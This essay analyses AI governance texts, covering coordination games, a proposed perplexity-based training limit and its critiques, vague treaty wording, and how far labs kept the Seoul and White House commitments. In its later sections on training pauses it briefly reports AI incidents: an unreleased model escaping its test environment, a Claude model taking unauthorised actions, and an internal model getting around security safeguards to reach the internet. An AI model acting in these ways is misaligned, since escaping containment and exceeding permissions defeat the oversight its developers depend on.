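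If the threshold is between 145 and 155, a chip in that range cuts the chance by about ten points. That is worth €1.50, and even a selfish player should buy. On these payoffs, the incentive disappears once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a dividing line of this kind, with cooperation succeeding on one side of it and failing on the other. Only four groups in ten succeeded on the favourable side, however, so even a little uncertainty seems to do harm. (With ten groups in each condition, the exact rates are rough.)

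Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better science could rescue an agreement halfway through. They put 240 people in groups of six, who paid into a common account over ten rounds. In some groups, players first learned only that the threshold for averting disaster lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, the experimenters unexpectedly narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 encouraged cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably so. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not work.

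These results are discouraging for AI red lines, because labs and governments disagree far more widely about where the danger begins, and some doubt that there is a sharp threshold. The first experiment is a little more encouraging, because it suggests that labs need not agree on whether a disaster would kill thousands of people or everyone. But its players knew that some disaster would follow if they missed the threshold, and a confident lab doesn't believe that.

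The games also differ from AI development in that chips add up, so one player's extra chips can make up for another's stinginess. If one lab builds something uncontrollable, the other labs' restraint cannot make up for it.

Barrett's theory of climate treaties offers a way to use the results. According to the theory, if avoiding a disaster is valuable enough and everyone knows where it begins, fear of it is enough to hold an agreement together. As Barrett explained to Climate Central, scientists can never reduce the uncertainty about the climate to almost nothing. Drafters on AI can't be sure where the danger begins either, but they can add a second threshold that everyone knows. Labs could agree on a limit and announce that if one of them crosses it, the others will start racing again. As in the repeated game with the two labs, a lab that crossed the limit would gain once and lose in every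 later round, provided its rivals noticed and responded. Even if the limit is in the wrong place, every lab will know where it is and what will happen if a lab crosses it.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure for such a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and he argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that labs should use it to compare models.

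A language model first learns from a huge body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers test it on text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

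*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures for loss, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

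Pachocki wanted labs to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. The labs would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor models by reading their written reasoning. He did not specify the first limit or the exact milestone, and OpenAI staff soon said that this was not yet a specific proposal.

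The first objection was that labs divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If one lab splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their models have losses per token of 1.00 and 0.76. The first would look about as capable as GPT-3.5, and the second would look exceptionally good at mathematics. This is fairly easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

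Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised harder problems on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the effort and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") reports these drawbacks with figures.

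First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but differ by 22 points.

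Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and reported evidence that faulty ones had contributed to recent incidents.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all the progress in between came from training after pretraining. This is the strongest historical evidence against a limit on pretraining performance, because a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have let through most of the advances of those years. A change in how OpenAI counted tokens may explain some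 of the flatness, but Kaplan's comparisons support the same conclusion.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a lab could game the limit. It could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would look like the worst model possible. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might find it hard to tell whether an unusual training method was also a trick. Larsen and colleagues add that labs could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then leap ahead as soon as someone broke it. Pachocki had also not specified who would judge disputes.

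They still support the idea because a simple limit would slow progress somewhat, and companies could amend it once they saw how it failed. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models.

Kaplan's objections show that loss should not be the only measure, but his suggestions are harder to turn into a limit. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but two labs could measure them honestly and get different answers, especially for the effect on research. One solution is a rule that applies as soon as a model crosses any of several limits, so that neither GPT-4.5 nor o3 is exempt because it does poorly on one measure. This would require negotiating more numbers.

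Even so, the number improved the argument. Within two weeks, a rival's chief scientist had answered with data and named other things to measure, which nobody could have done in reply to a call for "restraint".

### A date or none

With a date, actors know when to be ready, and everyone can see whether they were. A date can also reassure rivals that they will all stop together, as with the driftnet fleets. The Red Lines organisers chose the end of 2026 because they thought waiting longer would leave less room for effective action. Governments are about to miss that deadline, and another deadline from the same campaign probably wouldn't worry anyone.

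Interim dates may help actors reach a final target. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Manfred Milinski's team in which groups had ten rounds to reach a target, and some also had to reach a smaller target halfway. The groups with a halfway target were modestly more likely to reach the final one. Their contributions peaked in the middle, dropped sharply and then recovered. A text on AI might require labs to publish a testing method by March and use it by September.

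Calendar dates also suit AI badly because nobody knows what models will be able to do by a given date. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This wait starts whenever a lab finishes a model, so it is less likely to become obsolete than a fixed date.

Signatories also care when a restriction will end. The pause letter named a minimum of six months. The Statement on Superintelligence set conditions but no date, and a lab may read that as "never". Pachocki's milestones raise the same suspicion, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

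### Promises that depend on other promises

A lab that unconditionally promises to hold back risks being the only one to do so. It can reduce that risk by making a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only if named rivals do the same.

If every lab promises to stop once the others have stopped, they can all keep their word by racing forever. The commitments work better if they all take effect on the day the last named lab signs. In the two-lab assurance game, a lab that signs such a text gets 4 if the other also signs and both keep their word. If the other refuses, the commitment never starts and both labs race and get 2 each, as they would have done anyway. A lab therefore no longer needs to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival before signing, though it still has to worry that the rival will sign and cheat.

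If a text takes effect only when every named lab signs, each lab has a veto. If each of six labs is 90% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all six sign is only 53%. If any five are enough, the chance rises to 89%, but the signatories may then have to accept that one lab keeps racing. They could tolerate that under a rule on outside testing, but probably not under a halt to training.

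People can also use promises to show that they are willing to contribute more, even when there is no penalty for breaking them. Hurlstone and colleagues report an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni's team in which the software first made three players in each group of six contribute as much as possible, leaving them poorer than the other three, who contributed nothing. When players could then choose for themselves, the rich ones continued to contribute much less. Letting players announce how much they meant to contribute by the end greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the rich players could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor ones believed them. A leading lab might similarly win over a trailing one by being the first to say what it would give up, although real competitors are less likely to trust each other.

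Many existing promises have another kind of condition. For example, the Red Lines organisers quote OpenAI's rule that, for models with a critical level of cyber capability, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can apply this rule alone because the condition concerns its own safeguards and does not depend on its rivals, but the rule gives no other lab a reason to stop.

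### One sentence or several pages

The extinction statement has 22 words, the Call for Control has fewer than 250, and the Paris Call has more than 800. An engineer could remember the extinction statement but might not know how to act on it.

Suppose three people turn to these texts and the Statement on Superintelligence for help: the head of a lab deciding whether to train its next model, an outside evaluator whom a lab has just refused access, and a minister deciding whether to subsidise the country's own lab. The table lists one phrase from each text for each person.

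| Phrase | Lab: train the next model? | Evaluator: is the refusal wrong? | Minister: pay the subsidy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement: "should be a global priority" | No answer | No answer | No answer, though safety research looks worthwhile |
| Statement on Superintelligence: "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Not if it would be superintelligent | No answer | Not if the lab is trying to build superintelligence |
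| Call for Control: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Not if people could not control it | Perhaps, if the lab's own staff are not enough | Only if the lab can keep control |
| Paris Call: support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | No answer | Only if access was appropriate | No answer |

The extinction phrase excludes almost nothing. A lab that considers itself the most careful could even take it as a reason to train faster.

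The prohibition gives the minister the clearest answer in the table, because labs that aim for superintelligence often say so. It helps the lab less, because the phrase leaves unclear whether a model that surpasses every mathematician but makes poor decisions about other things is superintelligent.

The Call for Control offers the most guidance. It applies to a model that trains its own successor, to a swarm of agents and to systems nobody has thought of yet. But each lab can declare itself in control. Another passage would be more useful to evaluators. In it, the leaders want evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks" (President of the Republic of Finland), although what counts as sufficient is still open to dispute.

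The Paris phrase is the easiest to redraft because it already concerns a definite act. It might become:

> Before using a new frontier model for any purpose, including its own research, a developer will give an evaluator chosen by the national authority the same access its safety staff have for at least 30 days.

A lab could still train the model, but it could not start using it the next morning. The evaluator would have a clear complaint if the lab did. The minister would still have no answer about the subsidy, though the ministry might have to fund evaluators.

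Anthropic would probably sign, since it has already promised evaluators similar access and Amodei has asked Congress for longer waits. OpenAI might refuse unless Google and Meta joined, because a month is a long time to leave a finished model idle while competitors use theirs. Mistral AI might object that it has far less money to spend on delays, and the French government might well support it. Google, Meta and the Chinese labs had not signed even the weaker version. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters, could sign easily because the rule would hardly affect them. The redraft could therefore keep a fair number of signatories but lose several of the most important ones.

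### Escape words

The Paris signatories qualified the commitment to independent evaluation several times in one sentence. In the text published by Government.nl, developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A lab that currently admits no outside evaluators could argue that continuing to refuse them is consistent with its existing practices.

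Earlier in the same text, the signatories commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without any of these qualifications. An evaluator will cite the unqualified passage, and the lab will cite the qualified one. Long texts are more prone to this problem because each added paragraph can be quoted against the rest.

Some qualifications are legitimate, such as the words "within their control" in developers' promise to be able to shut down model operations. A company that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers, so without those words it would have to refuse to sign or make a promise it could not keep. Outsiders can also check whether the weights are public. The word "appropriate" is different because the lab that wants the exception also decides whether it applies. The exception for research whaling had the same flaw.

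A drafter who cannot remove "where appropriate" can make it harder to use by requiring anyone who relies on it to give their reasons publicly. British companies have long had to follow their code of good governance or explain publicly why they have not. A lab that turned away an evaluator could likewise have to publish its reasons within two weeks. An honest lab would have little to object to, and the evaluator could at least respond to the reasons given.

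### Vagueness as the price of a first agreement

Diplomats often leave a text vague on purpose because no one would sign a precise one. The ozone treaties are the best case for doing this. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer but accepted no limits on any chemical. Two years later, many of them accepted limits in the Montreal Protocol. The vague agreement had required little of them and had got them used to working together.

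The AI summits, by contrast, became vaguer between Seoul and New Delhi. One difference is that the governments at Vienna also arranged talks on a protocol and set 1987 as the target, whereas nobody had the job of following up on the Seoul thresholds.

It is therefore reasonable to accept vague wording to reach agreement if the text also fixes who will make it precise and by when. Otherwise, signatories can take credit for agreeing and resist every later attempt to define what they agreed to. Drafters on AI also have less time than those on ozone had, because a company could train several generations of models in the two years that separated the Vienna Convention from the Montreal Protocol.

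A weak text may also make a stronger one less likely by letting politicians believe they have dealt with the problem. Larsen and colleagues consider this risk for the perplexity limit and judge that the benefit of a first standard probably outweighs it. Their argument is stronger for a flawed numerical limit than for a vague principle, because people can see when a numerical limit has failed.

### Several texts, or one text several times

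By early December 2026, a lab looking for a common purpose could choose among the Call for Control, the White House accord, the Paris Call, Pachocki's limits and Kaplan's longer list of measures, all less than three months old. If two labs each picked one of these five at random, they would pick the same one a fifth of the time. That is too low for the two-lab example, in which each lab needed to be more than two-thirds sure of the other.

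Each lab would favor measures that restrict it less, which may be worse than choosing at random. A lab that gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning will like a limit on pretraining, while one that relies on bigger pretraining runs will prefer almost any other measure. Both can then claim to follow a common standard and accuse each other of ignoring it.

But repetition can build a focal point. A dozen signs in a department store are no problem if they all point to the same information booth. The Paris signatories took care to present their text as a continuation, listing the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments at Seoul, the G7 meeting at Evian, the Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Call for Control. Altman likewise tied the perplexity proposal to the White House accord, in which labs had agreed to establish standards and best practices.

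This is convincing for some demands. Independent evaluation appears in the Call for Control, the Paris Call and both of Amodei's essays, so a lab can reasonably expect its rivals to know that people want it. The texts do not agree on when to stop training. The Paris Call refers back to the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but each company sets its own.

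Even on evaluation, the wording differs between texts. Evaluators should have "sufficient" access in one, access "where appropriate" in another and the same access as an employee in a third. A lab that wants to do as little as possible can choose the weakest version and expect its rivals to do the same. Repeating a commitment would work better if drafters copied, word for word, the strongest earlier sentence their signatories could accept and added a line stating which text prevails if they conflict.

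## Checking whether anyone acted on the text

Uptake, the last of the five tests for a text, is much harder to establish than compliance, because a company can keep a promise that changed none of its plans. Researchers and campaigners have graded AI promises since 2023, and most have measured compliance because outsiders can see it.

### How to look for uptake

1. Name the conduct. Someone has to settle in advance which acts would count as following the text. "Publish a framework by the next summit" is easy to check, and "prioritise safety" is not.
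2. Record that conduct before and after. Observers counted the driftnet fleets' catch before the moratorium, and patrols counted the ships afterwards. With labs the first count is often missing, because outsiders rarely know what a lab had planned to train.
3. Compare signatories with non-signatories. If both groups changed equally, the cause is probably something else, such as a new law or a frightening accident. The comparison is rough because a company is more likely to sign when signing costs it little.
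4. Look for decisions that cite the text. A citation means more if the decision was expensive. A company that has made up its mind for commercial reasons can add a noble reference for free.
5. Ask what would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe this, so the answer is always an estimate, but the timing of a decision often helps.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best text for this check because they named both an act and a date. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI, the Chinese lab now called Z.ai, agreed to them on 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) describes them as the first such framework to include companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

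In the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, each company agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set the thresholds at which the company considered a risk intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If the company could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

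These are two separate promises. A few employees can write a framework in months, but a lab that abandons a model could lose billions of dollars and fall behind its competitors.

The deadline was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. By then 20 companies had signed, a total Longterm Wiki also gives. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. So roughly three in five kept this easy promise more or less on time. That share is slightly generous because xAI had published only a draft, which it did not finish until August.

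Three of the twelve companies had already published frameworks before the Seoul commitments were announced. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind four days before the announcement. The British government allowed for this in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which asked leading developers for frameworks "unless they have already done so". Google DeepMind may have hurried to be ready for Seoul, but the commitments cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks.

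The latecomers, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. Anthropic's example had been available to them for 17 months, and no law yet required a framework. Since they waited that long and then all published within days of the deadline, the deadline is the likely reason. This is probably the clearest sign so far that anyone has acted on an AI text, although it doesn't yet show a change in how anyone builds models.

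### What the frameworks contain and how they changed

A typical framework lists a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each, it describes how capable a model would have to be to cause serious harm and which safeguards the company would then need. The company tests whether its models have reached that level of capability.

Frameworks have sometimes affected decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons in the company's own policy. Anthropic cited that policy for a decision that took the company some effort, but the policy was older than the Seoul commitments.

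The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear rule about who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether anyone but the executives can halt a release. xAI has thresholds but no procedure for deciding what to do with a model that crosses one.

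Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of models. Meta added provisions on loss of control and detail on how it identifies risks, and Anthropic committed to external audits.

The promise that required sacrifice fared worse. Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as their models approach red lines. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced several binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, and said it would not necessarily follow them alone. In April 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded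 that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement.

It is hard to say whether any of these companies broke the Seoul promise, because each sets its own thresholds and can move one it is about to cross while still complying with the wording.

The retreat is defensible, because a lab that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, but the form of the new conditions is a problem. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depended on many companies in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, that no company would move first, and that nobody had defined what would trigger or end the pause.

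The index covers nine companies, seven of them Seoul signatories. Its evidence goes up to 3 June 2026, and the companies supplied some of the information about implementation.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Safety framework in mid-2026 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | C |
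| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not published | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | F |
| DeepSeek | No | Not published | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not published | F |

Five of the seven signatories have a framework and neither of the two non-signatories does, but the difference may reflect nationality rather than the commitments, since all five are American companies or belong to one and both non-signatories are Chinese. Among the three Chinese companies, the one that signed has published no more than the two that did not. Mistral AI, the only independent European lab in the table, is more than a year late with its framework.

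The comparison gets even harder to interpret from 2026 on. California's frontier AI law now requires large developers to publish frameworks, and the European Union has its own rules, so an American lab that updates its framework may just be obeying the law. The Future of Life Institute connects the latest round of updates to approaching legal deadlines.

### Scoring the promises to the White House

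Earlier, in July 2023, seven American companies had agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments, from testing their models for dangerous abilities to marking AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the results.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the monitoring themselves. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original. For each indicator, they searched for public evidence from each company and gave it one point if they found enough and none otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

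The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this, and the best three got two points out of three. Wang and colleagues give the average for this item as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but the individual scores they describe fit 17%. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

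Some high scores mean little. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images averages 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got full marks for it. Every company reported what its models can do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

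Low scores are ambiguous too. The companies had promised to protect their weights, but not to publish how they did so. A company may therefore have scored zero because it lacked security or because it sensibly kept the details private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each security measure, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could presumably disclose a little more.

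The study measures carefully what companies disclose, but it is weak evidence of whether they acted on their commitments. It has no scores from before the promises and no comparison group of companies that made none. Its automated searches covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, several months before the first companies signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, even though both groups had had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments, which would mean those companies had less to change.

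One commitment did lead to a new arrangement between rivals. The companies had promised to share information about risks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the same month, later signed an agreement to do so. The agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to misuse or break into them, and dangerous new abilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had "successfully shared" such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

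### Grades for companies and governments

The latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, rates how well companies are doing on safety, regardless of what they promised. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and governance. It also sent a questionnaire to the nine companies, and five returned it. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, which the institute averaged.

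No company got an overall grade above C+. The best grade for preparing for systems that could match or exceed human abilities was D+, and six companies failed in that area. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, Meta improved, three stayed the same and four fell. The New Delhi summit and the early campaign for the Statement on Superintelligence took place between the two editions, so there is no sign here that the growing number of texts was improving the industry as a whole. But the experts may have become stricter as the models became more dangerous, in which case an unchanged grade could hide some improvement.

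The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. A company that is good at publishing will therefore get better grades than an equally careful one that publishes little. The institute also has a stake in the subject. It organised the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. One of its seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. None of this makes the grades wrong, but a sceptical lab would prefer to be graded by someone else.

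For governments, the longest-running scores come from the G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto. They pick some commitments from each summit, including ones on AI, and follow what every member does until about the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The groups then convert the average into a percentage, so −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%. If four of eight members comply fully and the other four partly, the average is 0.5 and the score is 75%.

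A score of 75% is less impressive when the commitment is easy to keep, such as a promise to "advance discussions" on AI. A government that had budgeted for an AI programme before the summit can count it as compliance afterwards. The scores are useful for comparing members on the same promise, but much less useful for comparing a vague promise with a strict one. The vague one will usually score higher, so a summit could improve its record just by promising less.

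Companies can take part directly in one G7 exercise by filling in a long questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes their answers. Of the six companies in the AI Safety Index that are based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted answers, and Meta, xAI and Mistral AI had not. The three that submitted answers are the same three labs that already had safety frameworks when the Seoul commitments appeared.

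### What governments did after Bletchley

The governments at Bletchley promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI, and they followed up. Several founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their dangers. They then linked the institutes in a network and backed an international scientific report. The dates only partly support the claim, often made by supporters of the summits, that the institutes, the network and the report all resulted from the Bletchley Declaration.

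Britain's institute began as a taskforce, which the government set up in the first half of 2023 with £100 million. On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute. The American government announced its own institute on 1 November, the first day at Bletchley and two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The declaration did not yet exist, so it cannot have caused either government to act. The summit itself is a likelier influence, because it gave both governments a date by which to have something to show, as the Paris summit did for the companies.

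The later institutes have a stronger connection to the summits. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed the same year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that more countries have since set up government-backed institutes. Some of these governments would probably have wanted a testing body anyway once they saw what the models could do. But they might have given the job to an existing regulator, and the new bodies are similar enough to suggest that the governments were copying the British and American ones.

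In an annex to the Seoul Declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, leaders declared only that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. DailyAI's report that ten nations had set up a network of institutes at Seoul was therefore premature. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members were the European Union and nine countries, not including China. Nobody had planned such a network before the summits, so it is fair to count it as their result.

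Governments then began dropping the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. Days after the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. In June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The new names could mean that governments had given up the purpose they declared at Bletchley, or that they had found a way to continue the work under leaders who disliked the old vocabulary. The second reading fits the British institute fairly well, since it went on testing models for dangerous abilities. The American case is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that gave the institute access to their models, and Wang and colleagues found no other companies that shared non-public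 information with the US government in this way. The body that inherited those agreements now has a brief stressing standards and American competitiveness. It is harder to abolish an organisation than to drop a sentence from a declaration, so an issuer who wants a purpose to survive an election should try to set up an office with staff.

The International AI Safety Report is the development that depended most on Bletchley. No comparable project was under way before the governments there agreed to support a review of the science. Britain commissioned the review, and Yoshua Bengio has led it since. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 before Paris, and a second in February 2026 before New Delhi. Around a hundred experts contributed to each full report, with advice from nominees of some 30 countries and several international organisations.

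The report's effects are less clear. It summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. The governments that nominated experts later issued summit declarations that hardly mentioned risk, and the United States declined to back the second edition. The report may still have made officials better informed, which could matter when they write laws, but no one has yet traced a particular decision to it.

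### Anthropic's training delay

All these cases involve promises between several parties, but in the autumn of 2026 one lab, Anthropic, acted on a purpose that its own chief executive had declared. Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

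*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the pause. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that is three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects.

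Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused training that summer, and those pauses show roughly what would have happened without the essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and let each team return only once it had met set criteria.

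Labs therefore do pause when something goes badly wrong, whether or not they have stated a purpose. But Amodei said no incident had prompted the November delay, which makes it the best candidate for a sacrifice that follows from a declared purpose. It could also be a late reaction to the summer, when Anthropic had learned that its security was inadequate and that it could survive a pause.

The first count is also hard to verify. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had planned to start training in November only when Amodei told them it had not started then. They have only his word for the original date, and large training runs also slip for ordinary reasons. His account is probably accurate, since many employees would know if it were not. But a rival deciding how far to trust Anthropic would want better evidence.

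#### How much time it bought

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect with its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic's research did not stop, so the company will start training later but with better methods.

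Anthropic therefore gives up weeks of its few-month lead over rivals, while the world gains only a few days.

Anthropic's other new measure may achieve more. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the lab kept this up while AI research was becoming automated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay accumulates because the wait applies to each new model.

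Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They use the same underlying model of AI progress as Lifland, so the two results are not independent. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse. Amodei had written in September about what labs could do with "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would provide far less time than that, even with a 60-day wait.

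Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland sees some value in practising the technique, but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Both judge the delay by how much it reduces danger, and by that measure it is tiny. It is more useful as evidence that a lab will give something up for its stated purpose.

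#### Whether anyone followed

No rival is known to have delayed training in response to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI replied the same day with a text, its proposal for shared limits, *People must remain in control of the future*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but that delay also followed an incident, in which an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

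Five days is too short to judge. Amodei has a theory, the "Race to the Top", about why others might follow later. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. In his experience, other companies take much more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done this. If he is right, at least one rival should adopt a waiting period or announce a voluntary delay in the coming months without an accident forcing it to. If none does by mid-2027, the theory will look doubtful for practices that slow a lab down.

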